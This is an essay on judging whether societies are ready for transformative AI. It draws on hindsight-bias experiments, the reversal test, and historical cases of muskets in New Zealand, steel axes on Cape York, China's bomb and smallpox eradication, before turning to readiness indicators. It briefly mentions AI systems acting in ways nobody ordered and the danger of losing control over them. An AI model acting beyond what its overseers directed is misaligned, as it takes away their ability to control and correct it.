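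People may also choose an analogy because it suits a view they already hold. When Schuman and Corning studied which earlier war Americans compared with the war in Iraq, 84% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans chose Vietnam over the Second World War. These figures don't establish whether the politics or the comparison came first, but few of these people can have become Democrats because of an analogy about Iraq. Similarly, someone already worried about AI may compare it to nuclear weapons, and someone already hopeful may compare it to electricity. A simple precaution is to ask people for their view of AI policy both before and after they hear the analogy. If they already held the view, the analogy illustrates it but adds no support for it.

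Knowing how the story ended can mislead people too. In a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes judgements about it. Students first read about 150 words on a little-known war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes, different for each group, as the true one, so three of these groups received a false ending.

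In one run of the experiment, with 20 students in each group, students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. The Gurkhas' chances rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won, and the estimates for both kinds of stalemate rose in the same way. Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who thought the British had won attached great importance to the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while students who thought the Gurkhas had won attached much less importance to it.

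Some of this could be sensible learning, since an outcome is evidence about the forces that produced it. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. A further 94 students, asked to guess the answers of students who had not seen an ending, rated it 8.7 points too high. The students could not set aside what they knew, and they attributed that knowledge to others who did not have it.

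FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The successful study, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failed replications, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), also looked at depressive symptoms. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues found a similar bias in judgements about the future in a second experiment with 608 people, with an effect of 0.40.

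An effect of 0.60 among 890 people is hard to explain by chance, and other psychologists have found hindsight bias in judgements of medical diagnoses, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. The two failures give more reason to doubt the exact size of the effect, or this questionnaire, than to doubt that the effect exists.

Hindsight bias cannot operate in its usual form on the story of a nuclear-armed Athens, because there is no real outcome to know. But the teller generally supplies an ending, and the listener also knows that the real Greeks went through decades of war between Athens and Sparta and were then conquered by Macedon. Both make ruin look like the natural result. A researcher could measure this effect with Fischhoff's design by giving some readers the setting alone and others the same setting with one of several endings, such as mutual destruction, a long armed peace, a single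 empire, or a religious ban that everyone obeys. If each group finds its own ending obvious, the certainty comes from having been told the ending. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme form of this danger as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

Neither kind of bias shows that the intuition is false. People can reach a true belief through biased reasoning, and the Greeks might indeed have destroyed themselves. But the experiments undermine the use of strong feeling as evidence, including an adviser's assurance to a minister that the answer is obvious.

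### Moving the date

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a check on another common source of error, the preference for things as they are. People who think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad should ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they think it would, they are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best available, and they should explain why. If they can't, they have reason to suspect status quo bias.

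The paper's main example was human intelligence. Many people object to raising it with drugs or genetic technology and would also object to lowering it, though it would be quite a coincidence if the present level were ideal. Bostrom and Ord allowed that there can be good reasons to oppose a change in either direction. Evolution may have produced a balance that it would be foolish to disturb, or the change itself may be costly or risky even if the new level would be better.

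For transformative AI, the quantity to vary is the arrival date. The plain form of the test poses the greatest challenge to someone who is content with the present timetable and thinks that a ten-year delay and a ten-year acceleration would both be terrible. Someone who says that today is too early has objected in only one direction, so their view is not yet shown to be inconsistent. They can still learn something by asking whether arrival in 1926 would have been worse and arrival in 2126 would be better, and why.

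In some respects 1926 looks much worse. Doctors had no antibiotics, European empires ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, Mussolini was dismantling what remained of Italian democracy, and many respectable scientists supported eugenics. An AI that made its owners' values permanent would have preserved some bad ones. But no state had a nuclear weapon, and nobody could order DNA by post or attack a power station through a computer network. Over the next century, institutions improved in many countries while the means of doing harm multiplied. Whether the world was less ready in 1926 depends on the danger in question. Calling 1926 "too early" hides this, because the phrase suggests that readiness rises steadily over time.

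Another difficulty with the 1926 example is that nobody alive then could have built such a system. It would have had to come from outside, which may explain much of our alarm at the idea.

The judgement about 2126 is a forecast. Somebody might expect that by then researchers will have learned how to make powerful AI reliably do what its makers intend, or that governments will have agreed on inspections. Their reason for waiting is then the research or the agreement, and it makes sense to ask who is working on it, how fast it is going and how anyone would know it was finished. By 2126 none of this might have happened, and there could have been another major war like the one in the last hundred years that killed tens of millions of people. A person who cannot name anything that would improve by 2126 has given no reason to think the world would be readier.

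Some people will find every date too early. They may be right to oppose the technology, but their objection isn't about readiness, and no amount of preparation would answer it.

Bostrom and Ord also offered a "double reversal" test for cases where people might be worried about the disruption of changing. They imagined a society that uses gene therapy to offset a water pollutant that would lower everyone's intelligence. Later the pollutant disappears, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless people prevent it. Few would want to prevent it, which suggests that they don't object to higher intelligence itself.

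A similar test is possible with dates. Suppose an unexpected obstacle delays AI by ten years and everybody adjusts their plans. Then somebody finds a way round the obstacle that would restore the original date. People who thought the original date too early should want to leave the discovery unused, and people who thought it about right should want to use it. If members of both groups would rather keep the new timetable because they have got used to it, then neither group had a firm view about readiness.

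### Comparing the cases feature by feature

Even if an intuition passes these checks, it supports a policy on AI only to the extent that AI resembles the weapons and we resemble the Greeks. Critics of the analogy point to several differences, but there is a reply with some merit to each.

We judge the ancient Greeks from outside, with 2,400 years of later knowledge. We know what radiation does to people, and we can list what the Greeks would have needed to learn. There is no society more advanced than ours to do the same for us, so we cannot simply assume the same confidence when we judge ourselves. I think this objection seriously weakens sweeping claims that humanity is immature, because anyone making them belongs to humanity and has no better vantage point than anyone else.

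This problem is less serious for narrower findings. A society can notice, without help from the future, that it has no way to trace an attack or recall an order. The Greeks understood the general danger. They told of Phaethon, who borrowed his father's sun chariot, could not control the horses and nearly burned the earth. But they lacked the specific knowledge that an assessor today can look for.

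Unlike a bomb, which only destroys, AI may help its users prepare. The same systems that make an attack easier could find flaws in software before criminals do, or speed up the design of vaccines. This difference is a reason not to treat AI as a weapon. But the help has to come in time, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of the problems will arrive before AI can assist with them. It also has to reach the people who need it. A hospital gains little from a model that could design a vaccine if no factory can make the doses. The comparison with a bomb can also understate the danger, because a bomb has no goals, while an AI system might act in ways that nobody ordered.

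The Greeks in the story receive their weapons suddenly, while people can learn from weaker AI systems before powerful ones exist. Engineers see early versions fail, companies find out how customers use them, and legislators have some years of small scandals to study. The usual reply is that very fast progress would make powerful AI arrive suddenly too. If a decade of development took place in one year, AI would still pass through every stage, but people would have about five weeks to learn from each stage that used to last a year.

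Even when AI develops at an ordinary pace, it is mainly the people building it who learn from the process. A country that buys AI or gets it through diffusion may have learned very little from the failures of a laboratory abroad, so the technology may arrive there nearly as suddenly as a gift. Building a technology also teaches people more about how it works than about how to govern it. The readiness of a company that builds AI should therefore be judged separately from that of the society around it.

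The story also tends to leave out ancient institutions. Greek states made treaties, sent disputes to arbitration and belonged to religious leagues. Members of the league that looked after the sanctuary at Delphi swore not to destroy one another's cities or cut off their water. The Athenian assembly could also reverse its decisions. In 427 BC, according to the historian Thucydides, it voted to kill all the adult men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, and sent a ship with the order. The next day the citizens regretted it, held a second debate and sent another ship, which arrived just in time to stop the massacre.

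So the Greeks were not simply too immature for powerful weapons, but the Mytilene case also shows that their ability to correct a mistake depended on their technology. The assembly's second vote saved the city because the first order went by rowed ship, with a head start of only about a day. If the Athenians had used a weapon that struck within the hour, an equally remorseful assembly would have been too late. Eleven years later they captured the island of Melos, killed the men and enslaved the women and children, and did not reverse that decision. A judgment of readiness should therefore compare an institution with the speed and scale of the power it must restrain, which people can do for a modern government as well as an ancient one.

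### What is left of the intuition

The imagined cases still show that a recipient can hold more power than it has the care, knowledge or institutions to use safely. This is useful because some people assume that societies always learn to use their tools safely. The cases do not show how likely such a mismatch is with AI. Nor do they show when a society will be ready, since that depends on what people do in the meantime. They also do not settle which policy to choose, since the same fear could lead a government to delay the technology, police it, build defences or redesign it.

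The story is more useful as a source of questions about a particular recipient, such as how many people can use the power, how soon they would notice a mistake and whether they could still reverse it. Historians can ask the same questions about societies that received powerful technology before others thought them ready. Outsiders judged poorly in at least one famous case, since many of the American predictions about China's bomb in the 1960s turned out to be wrong.

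## What happened when powerful technology reached less prepared societies

History can show what people actually did when they acquired a powerful technology they had not developed, which the story of the nuclear-armed Greeks leaves out. Choosing cases is difficult because it is easy to find one technology that ruined a people and another that saved one. A reasonable rule is to take cases in which a society gained a large jump in capability, had little part in developing it, and left a record good enough to establish the outcome. Muskets in New Zealand, steel axes in northern Australia, China's atomic bomb, and smallpox vaccine in countries with few clinics all roughly qualify. China fits least well because its own engineers built the bomb, though other countries had worked out the physics and the Soviet Union had helped at the start. The case is still worth including because American officials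 wrote down in advance what they thought China would do.

### Muskets in New Zealand

Māori tribes fought one another long before Europeans came, generally hand to hand and in autumn, after storing food for the winter. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, these wars were often ritualised and caused relatively few deaths. The first muskets made little difference. Traders sold old and unreliable guns, and when the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took a few into battle around 1807, it lost. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* says the opposing chief, Murupaenga, ordered his warriors to drop to the ground as Ngāpuhi took aim. They then closed the distance before Ngāpuhi could reload.

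One of the survivors, Hongi Hika, and his wife Turikātuku, who was his closest adviser, believed that Ngāpuhi would be unbeatable with enough muskets. In 1821 he returned from England by way of Sydney, where he had picked up about 300 muskets. The next year some 3,000 Ngāpuhi attacked Mātakitaki, a group of three forts where about 5,000 Waikato people had taken shelter. The people inside were unfamiliar with the sound of gunfire, and they panicked and ran. A bridge collapsed under them, and many died in the crush. Perhaps 1,500 people died that day.

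Other tribes now needed muskets too. Keane's *Musket wars* puts the price of one gun in 1820 at 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. Captives did much of the farming, so a tribe that took more captives could grow more food, buy more guns and take still more captives. Te Papa, the national museum, points out that owners also needed a steady supply of powder and lead, which kept them dependent on the traders. Tribes that fell behind in acquiring muskets often had to flee, and the land around present-day Auckland was mostly empty between 1825 and 1835.

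Displaced tribes carried the violence to people who had taken no part in the race. In 1835 about 900 members of two Māori tribes sailed on a European ship to the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres to the east. The islanders, the Moriori, had followed a law against killing for 24 generations. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopaedia, the younger Moriori men argued that they should fight because they outnumbered the newcomers two to one, but the elders held that the law was a covenant with their gods. The invaders killed around 300 people and enslaved the rest, though Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* puts the first killings at just over 200. By 1862 violence, despair and European diseases had left only 101 Moriori alive.

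The death toll on the mainland is much less certain. Keane puts it at about 20,000, including indirect deaths. The demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai, in Te Ara's *Taupori Māori*, estimate that war caused perhaps 700 of some 4,000 deaths a year between 1810 and 1840, which gives about the same total. On this account, new diseases mattered more than muskets. But Simon Chapple, writing in the NZ Herald, notes that estimates of war deaths run from 300 to 2,000 a year and that none rests on a coherent method. Over 30 years, that is 9,000 to 60,000 deaths. He also thinks the usual figure of 100,000 Māori in 1769 could be too low by half, so nobody can say with confidence what share of the population died.

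Historians also disagree about how far the guns were to blame. Angela Ballara argues that these wars were about custom and old scores and would have happened anyway, though muskets made them more destructive. Tom Brooking, as summarised in NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, doubts that a slow weapon, unreliable beyond 50 metres, was much use in battle. Several historians give more weight to the potato, another European import. It needed less ritual care than the sweet potato, so women and slaves could grow it while men went to war, and war parties could carry it on long marches. In 1819, two branches of Ngāpuhi went to war without using their muskets, because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. This supports Ballara's emphasis on custom, and it shows that they evidently understood the danger of the weapon and could restrain themselves, at least towards relatives.

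By the mid-1830s large battles had become rare. James Belich argues that the wars stopped "when and because everyone had" muskets and potatoes. Export records give him some support. Hepburn-Roper (2022), in *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, counted more than 18,000 muskets shipped to New Zealand in the 1830s, roughly one for every four or five Māori. If the number of guns had driven the killing, the 1830s should have been worse than the 1820s. The uneven spread of guns among tribes in the 1820s seems to have mattered more. But other things changed at the same time. Māori builders had designed a new kind of fort, with firing trenches behind a double fence and bundles of green flax to deaden the shot. Christian converts preached peace, disease and long campaigns had worn people out, and British officials sometimes stepped in. Māori society adapted to the musket, but it took about 20 years,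 and thousands of people died in the meantime.

### Steel axes on Cape York

In a 1952 paper, the American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp argued that a steel axe can be a dangerous gift, even though it seems much safer than a musket. The paper became a classic of anthropology, and a journal for missionaries reprinted it as *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1960). In the 1930s Sharp had lived among the Yir Yoront, who hunted and gathered on the west coast of Cape York in northern Australia.

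Only Yir Yoront men owned stone axes. Women, who cut most of the firewood, had to borrow one from a husband or other male relative, and each request confirmed who was senior to whom. The stone came from quarries hundreds of kilometres to the south, and men traded spears for it with regular partners, often at large seasonal gatherings. Then missionaries began giving out steel axes as wages and presents, including to women and young men. Some older men began borrowing axes from the women and young men who had always borrowed from them. The trading partnerships weakened, and the gatherings lost part of their purpose. Steel axes saved labour, but Sharp thought people mostly used the extra time to sleep.

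Sharp also predicted that the Yir Yoront would abandon their beliefs altogether, after which missionaries might help them build new ones. He wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". Yir Yoront myths assigned everything in the world to a clan and explained where it came from, but they gave no origin for the axe or the many other foreign goods arriving with it.

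In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor describes how he went to check in 1968 by moving to Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that included some Yir Yoront and members of neighbouring groups whom Sharp had also studied. The settlement looked devoutly Christian on paper, with some 270 baptisms, but adults and children could recite their clan's sacred associations, and they behaved in the bush as if it were full of spirits. Women still borrowed axes from the men who owned them. People had added white men, guns and pencils to their myths, and had identified the Christian God with a local figure who lived in the sky. When the government's prefabricated houses made it impractical to abandon a home after a death, residents invented a ceremony to reopen it.

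Taylor thinks Sharp misunderstood how the beliefs worked. Sharp recorded more than 220 sacred associations for one clan of about 40 people and concluded that the system covered the whole world, so anything new would break it. Taylor found no clan with a list nearly as long. The people he knew did not expect their own myths to explain everything, and assumed that Europeans had stories for European things. He thinks the anxiety Sharp saw was a short-lived worry about getting a regular supply of goods.

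This isn't a clean test of the forecast, because a mission, a state government and a cash economy all reached Edward River along with the axes. Not everything had turned out well, either. The last initiation ceremony took place in 1946, and by the 1980s the settlement suffered from widespread drinking, violence and neglect of children. Taylor does not blame the axe for this, but he records what residents said when alcohol caused trouble: they lacked the story for it, and "We don't know how to use it yet." They were judging their own readiness, and more specifically than Sharp had. Sharp had observed quite accurately how the axe disturbed people's relations, but he went wrong when he assumed the disturbance would continue and didn't consider what people would do about it.

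### China's bomb

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. Soviet help began to decline in 1959. By the time John F. Kennedy became president, American officials knew that China was working on a bomb but knew very little else about the programme. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

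Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified papers to reconstruct what John F. Kennedy's government considered doing about China's nuclear programme. William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, remembered the president wondering aloud about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese plants. In June 1963 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in his journal that a White House meeting had touched on an "accidental drop" on the plants. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the official published record leaves this passage out. Kennedy's officials asked Moscow about acting together, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rebuffed them. They then talked to the government on Taiwan about a commando raid. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied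 air strikes, including some with American nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser under both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a strike. In 1988 he dismissed the episode as talk without real intent. That is hard to accept, because Burr and Richelson's documents include contingency plans, though these don't prove that the government had decided to act.

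China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) contains many of the forecasts that American officials and their advisers had made beforehand, which differed widely.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961 | A nuclear China would be more "truculent and militant" | Border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969, and better relations with the United States from 1971 |
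| Institute for Defense Analyses, 1962 | A greater risk that China would escalate a war to nuclear use | China has never used a nuclear weapon in war |
| RAND Corporation, 1962 | Chinese policy would stay "cautious and rational" | Broadly right towards the United States |
| State Department intelligence bureau, 1963 | No "rash military action", but probing wherever China saw weakness | Largely right, with 1969 as a possible exception |
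| Joint intelligence estimate, 1963 | A plutonium bomb, possibly by early 1964 | The date was close, but the bomb used uranium |
| Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, 1964 | By 1980, a serious conflict could mean 100 million American deaths | In 1980 China was only just testing a missile at the range needed to reach most of the United States |

In a longer State Department study, the planner Robert Johnson argued that the United States would remain so much stronger that China would gain little from a bomb except protection from attack. He concluded that "present policies require no change", as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He also warned that bombing might miss important plants and that China would continue its programme anyway. American analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium and did not believe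 that the uranium plant at Lanzhou could yet supply one, so a raid based on their assumptions might have missed the bomb's real source of fuel.

The better forecasters considered what China's leaders would want, given how weak they were, while the alarmed ones focused mostly on what the weapons could do. This difference doesn't support a firm rule, because luck and later events helped the optimists. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China test-fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead over its own territory. In March 1969 its troops ambushed Soviet border guards, and that summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants. American officials also worried that China's bomb would lead its neighbours to want one, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

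Some of the forecasts allowed for so many outcomes that they could hardly have been proved wrong. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), a joint estimate, admitted that "the gaps in our information remain substantial". It predicted that China would react rationally to its success but did not exclude "radical new external courses". Richard Ewing, a State Department analyst, wanted to delete the sentence about new courses because he thought its only use was to let the agencies claim afterwards that they had given a warning.

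Judging another society unready can itself cause harm if it leads a stronger state to attack. In 1963 and 1964, officials considered a preventive strike against China because they thought it could not be trusted with a nuclear bomb, and the possibility of such a strike was among the gravest dangers of the episode.

### Smallpox vaccine where there were few clinics

Smallpox killed about 2 million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The vaccine was then about 170 years old, and rich countries had already used it to eliminate the disease at home. The countries that still had smallpox were mostly poor. Many had few doctors, bad roads and hardly any refrigerators, and ordinary liquid vaccine spoiled within days in the heat.

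Many experts expected the smallpox eradication campaign to fail. The biologist René Dubos had written in 1965 that eradication programmes would end up as curiosities on library shelves. According to Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, even the head of the WHO thought eradication was impossible. They had good reason for doubt, because the WHO's malaria campaign was then failing at great expense in many of the same countries.

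The campaign's staff went ahead without waiting for better health services. They used a freeze-dried vaccine that stayed potent for a month at body temperature and, from 1968, a forked needle that held one drop of vaccine between its prongs. A villager could learn to use the needle in minutes, and with it a vial vaccinated about four times as many people. A successful vaccination left a scar, so a supervisor could check the vaccinators' work by walking through a village.

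They also changed whom they vaccinated. The original plan was to reach 80% of the population in each country. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced an outbreak with too little vaccine to reach that target. He asked missionaries with two-way radios to report cases in their districts, then vaccinated the people around each case and in the places they were likely to visit. Smallpox disappeared from the region within about six months. The method suited smallpox because the disease has an unmistakable rash and no animal host, it spreads fairly slowly, and the vaccine works even a few days after exposure.

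In India, which had far more people and travel, health workers needed years to make the method work. The country reported over 180,000 cases in 1974, its worst year in decades. More than 100,000 health workers then searched house by house, and India had its last case in May 1975. The last natural case anywhere was in a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977. The whole campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of it.

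Historians have since qualified this heroic account. Paul Greenough documented how vaccinators in South Asia, sometimes with police support, broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. Sanjoy Bhattacharya has argued that accounts by foreign advisers understate the work of Indian officials and field staff, who often disagreed with the advisers and with each other. Earlier mass vaccination had also made many people immune already, so the effect of Foege's method is hard to isolate.

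The final outbreak of smallpox was in England in 1978. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of the disease after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. Britain was far better prepared for smallpox than Somalia by most general measures, but the live virus kept at the university created a danger that a Somali village did not face.

### Whether new nuclear states can be trusted

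China was the fifth state to test a nuclear weapon, and the argument about it came back with each later state that tested one. In a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued, unusually, that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would probably make war rarer. He reasoned that leaders who start an ordinary war may hope to win with few losses, but those who face a nuclear rival know they could lose their cities, and even a small chance of this should make them careful. Waltz did not think a government had to be wise or democratic to understand this. It did have to keep reliable control of its weapons, have some that could survive an attack, and avoid having to fire them hastily on what might be a false alarm. He believed that even poor states could manage this with a small force they could hide or move.

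Scott Sagan, whose exchange with Waltz became a book in 1995, replied that governments do not make these decisions as single rational minds. Armed forces run the weapons, and they have their own routines, rivalries and secrets. He argued that officers tend to favour striking first and may neglect dull protective measures in favour of more weapons. They also have reasons to hide accidents, which makes accidents harder to learn from. Much of his evidence came from the United States, where he had found a long series of nuclear mishaps behind an apparently excellent safety record. He expected many new nuclear states to do worse because they had less money and, in some cases, military governments.

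The Chinese case supports both Waltz and Sagan in part. For years China had few nuclear weapons and a limited ability to protect them, yet nobody attacked, which fits Waltz's view that a little uncertainty is enough to deter. But the United States in 1964 and the Soviet Union in 1969 both considered attacking during that period, as Sagan's argument would predict. Civilians were among the keenest in the American case, so the willingness to consider an attack isn't confined to military officers.

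The experience of India and Pakistan did little to resolve the argument between Waltz and Sagan. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and started a war that killed over a thousand people. Waltz stressed that the war stayed small, while Sagan stressed that it happened at all and that Pakistani commanders had apparently thought their nuclear weapons made the incursion safe. They disagree mainly about how far leaders can be relied on to control what their organisations do in a crisis, and a handful of crises that ended well can't settle that.

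In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), the American anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined four common reasons for denying nuclear weapons to poorer countries: they cannot afford them, deterrence between them would be unstable, they lack the technical skill to keep the weapons safe, and their politics are too immature. The claim that "they cannot be trusted with it" rests largely on the last two. Gusterson argued that each reason also applied to the established nuclear powers. American bombers had crashed with nuclear weapons aboard. Missiles might need only minutes to fly between India and Pakistan, but American missiles in West Germany had been nearly as close to Soviet targets. He argued that people who noticed such faults abroad but overlooked them at home were treating a difference in power as a difference in maturity.

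This is a strong objection to a common way of talking, and the secret American debate of the early 1960s supports it. But it does not show that new nuclear states are safe. If American accidents are evidence of danger, so are similar accidents in Pakistan, and removing the double standard may simply leave more states that nobody should trust. Gusterson recognised this, and thought a consistent person could exclude newcomers out of open self-interest, accept them as Waltz did, or ask every nuclear state to disarm. The objection mostly does not apply to Sagan's argument, because he had tested it on Americans first.

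### How much a quiet record proves

Optimists about China can point to more than 60 years without the disaster. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely that outcome would have been if the danger had been serious.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a large nuclear war involving China was either 0.1% or 2%. The risk accumulates over the years, as it does with the number of bomb-holders in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. The chance of getting from 1964 to 2026 without such a war is 94% if the yearly risk was 0.1%, and 29% if it was 2%. The absence of such a war is therefore about 3.3 times as likely under the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the lower risk at about 77%. That still leaves almost a one in four chance that the yearly risk was 2% and people were lucky for decades.

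Counting the years without nuclear war leaves out the near misses. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks people who regard the nuclear danger as over are mistaking a pause for an end, and credits two Soviet officers with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. In October 1962, by some accounts, Vasili Arkhipov talked the captain of a submarine that American ships were harassing near Cuba out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, a satellite system reported five American missiles on their way, and Stanislav Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. Historians disagree about how close either event came to war, since witnesses differ about what happened on the submarine and Petrov's superiors could have ignored a warning from him. An admirer of Waltz may also count sensible officers among the safeguards and say that the safeguards worked. But if each such event had even a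 10% chance of ending in war, five of them would have had a 41% chance of producing at least one.

Outsiders know of few near misses in China's own forces. That is weak comfort, because most of the relevant Chinese archives remain closed.

The worst outcomes also leave fewer people to study them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* that survivors of a dangerous period such as the Cold War tend to conclude that it can't have been so dangerous, and that almost any policy looks good to people who are alive to judge it. In the example above, if a war would have killed half of the people who might later look back, 97% of those looking back in the safe case would see a quiet record, compared with 44% in the dangerous case. A quiet record is now only 2.2 times as likely in the safe case. If a war would have killed everyone, all observers in both cases would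 see a quiet record, so they couldn't use it to tell the cases apart. This calculation treats the observer as a random pick from everyone who could be looking back. Some philosophers reject that step and argue that a person's own survival is ordinary evidence that should count in full.

None of this shows that a bolder policy would have been safer. Gwern's essay is sympathetic to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted the United States to force inspections on the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb. Several readers objected in the comments that such an ultimatum could have started the war it was meant to prevent. We would have to compare the danger of the policy people chose with the danger of alternatives that were never tried, and hindsight bias makes both harder to judge.

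Survivorship bias affects the older cases too. The Moriori case is documented because some Moriori survived and their elders recorded 1,561 deaths. A new weapon or disease may have wiped out other small societies, leaving nobody to describe what happened. A rule that requires a documented outcome excludes those societies, so the record probably makes outcomes look somewhat better than they were.

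### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

In these cases, a society's general development was a poor guide to how well it handled the technology. Some of the poorest countries in the world eradicated smallpox, while it escaped from a laboratory in one of the richest. Whether one group could use the technology to gain an advantage over another seems to have mattered more. A musket was most valuable to a tribe whose neighbours had none, so each purchase made the neighbours less safe and pushed them to buy as well. Vaccination, by contrast, also protects the people around the vaccinated person. AI could have either effect, depending on how it is used. A tool for finding flaws in software protects everyone if its owner publishes the repairs, but if the owner keeps the flaws secret, it gives them an advantage over others, as muskets did for Hongi.

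It also mattered whether anyone had adapted the technology to the people receiving it. The smallpox vaccine that reached Nigeria was less fragile than the liquid used in European clinics, and its makers had a stake in whether it worked there. Traders in Sydney had no such stake in how Māori used their guns. The missionaries on Cape York meant well but apparently gave little thought to who owned axes. Speed of feedback mattered too. Smallpox workers could see their mistakes within weeks, from missing scars or new cases, and correct them, whereas Ngāpuhi's victims had to learn about muskets while being attacked with them.

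Control by a small leadership may help to explain why China never used its nuclear weapons. Its leaders had only a few and knew that any use would bring ruin. In New Zealand, hundreds of Māori chiefs could buy muskets, and at first the tribes that had them faced little return fire. Time helped there too, because Māori eventually designed forts that could withstand musket fire, but most of the damage had already been done.

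These explanations are plausible, but four cases can't test them well, because the cases differ in all these respects at once, as well as in century, climate and religion. A critic could credit the results to almost any of these differences. Other cases would have suggested different conclusions. European weapons also reached Hawaii, where one chief, Kamehameha, conquered and unified the islands between 1782 and 1812. *Warfare and State Formation in Hawaii* (D'Arcy, 2003) notes that many people have credited the guns for this. The malaria campaign had expert backing, a powerful insecticide and many of the same recipients as the smallpox campaign, but it failed. The Afghan army collapsed in 2021 after years of American equipment and official readiness ratings, and including it would make the record look worse still.

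The verdicts also depend on whose losses count. Hongi Hika's forecast was correct for several years from the point of view of Ngāpuhi, but disastrous for the people at Mātakitaki. To learn how often such transfers go wrong, a historian would have to list every one in some region and period, and decide how much harm counts as failure, before looking at the results.

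## Measuring a country's readiness with indicators

A government that has to decide about AI soon can examine its own country using indicators, as disaster planners have long done. An indicator is something people can count, such as hospital beds, that stands in for something they can't observe directly, such as how well a region would get through an earthquake. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI. Companies test what a model can do before they release it, but the harm it does also depends on the country where people use it. A model that is good at breaking into computers is a bigger danger to a country whose hospitals run old software than to one whose hospitals install fixes promptly.

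### Building the measure

Anyone building a readiness measure first has to choose which outcome it covers. Gandhi and colleagues chose a society's resilience to the misuse of advanced AI for cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Several AI companies already set capability thresholds for these dangers, meaning levels of model ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI systems, but thought researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. A country could therefore do well on the framework without being ready for loss of control, the danger that worries many AI researchers most.

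They then sorted the conditions that affect resilience under three headings. Vulnerability covers the standing conditions that make a shock more likely to harm a society. Coping capacity covers the resources and systems that let the society respond and recover soon after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers the policies and investments that lower its risk over years. Finally, they suggested indicators for each heading, some of which are in the table.

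| | Cyber attacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on internet services, share of firms attacked | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, crowding, presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, number of security professionals, speed of installing fixes | Emergency plans, medical stockpiles, training for ambulance crews and doctors |
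| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders, long-term planning, AI systems that watch for outbreaks |

The headings overlap. A shortage of hospital beds is a standing weakness, but beds are also what a country uses to cope once people fall ill. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a shock would do if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated weakness from the ability to cope. They dropped the idea because it would be hard to put into practice. No country has gone through an epidemic without responding, so that harm can't be measured.

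Coping and adapting can also conflict. A hospital copes with a cyber attack by restoring its old system, whereas adapting might mean scrapping that system. Investments in adapting do little good if the danger arrives before they take effect.

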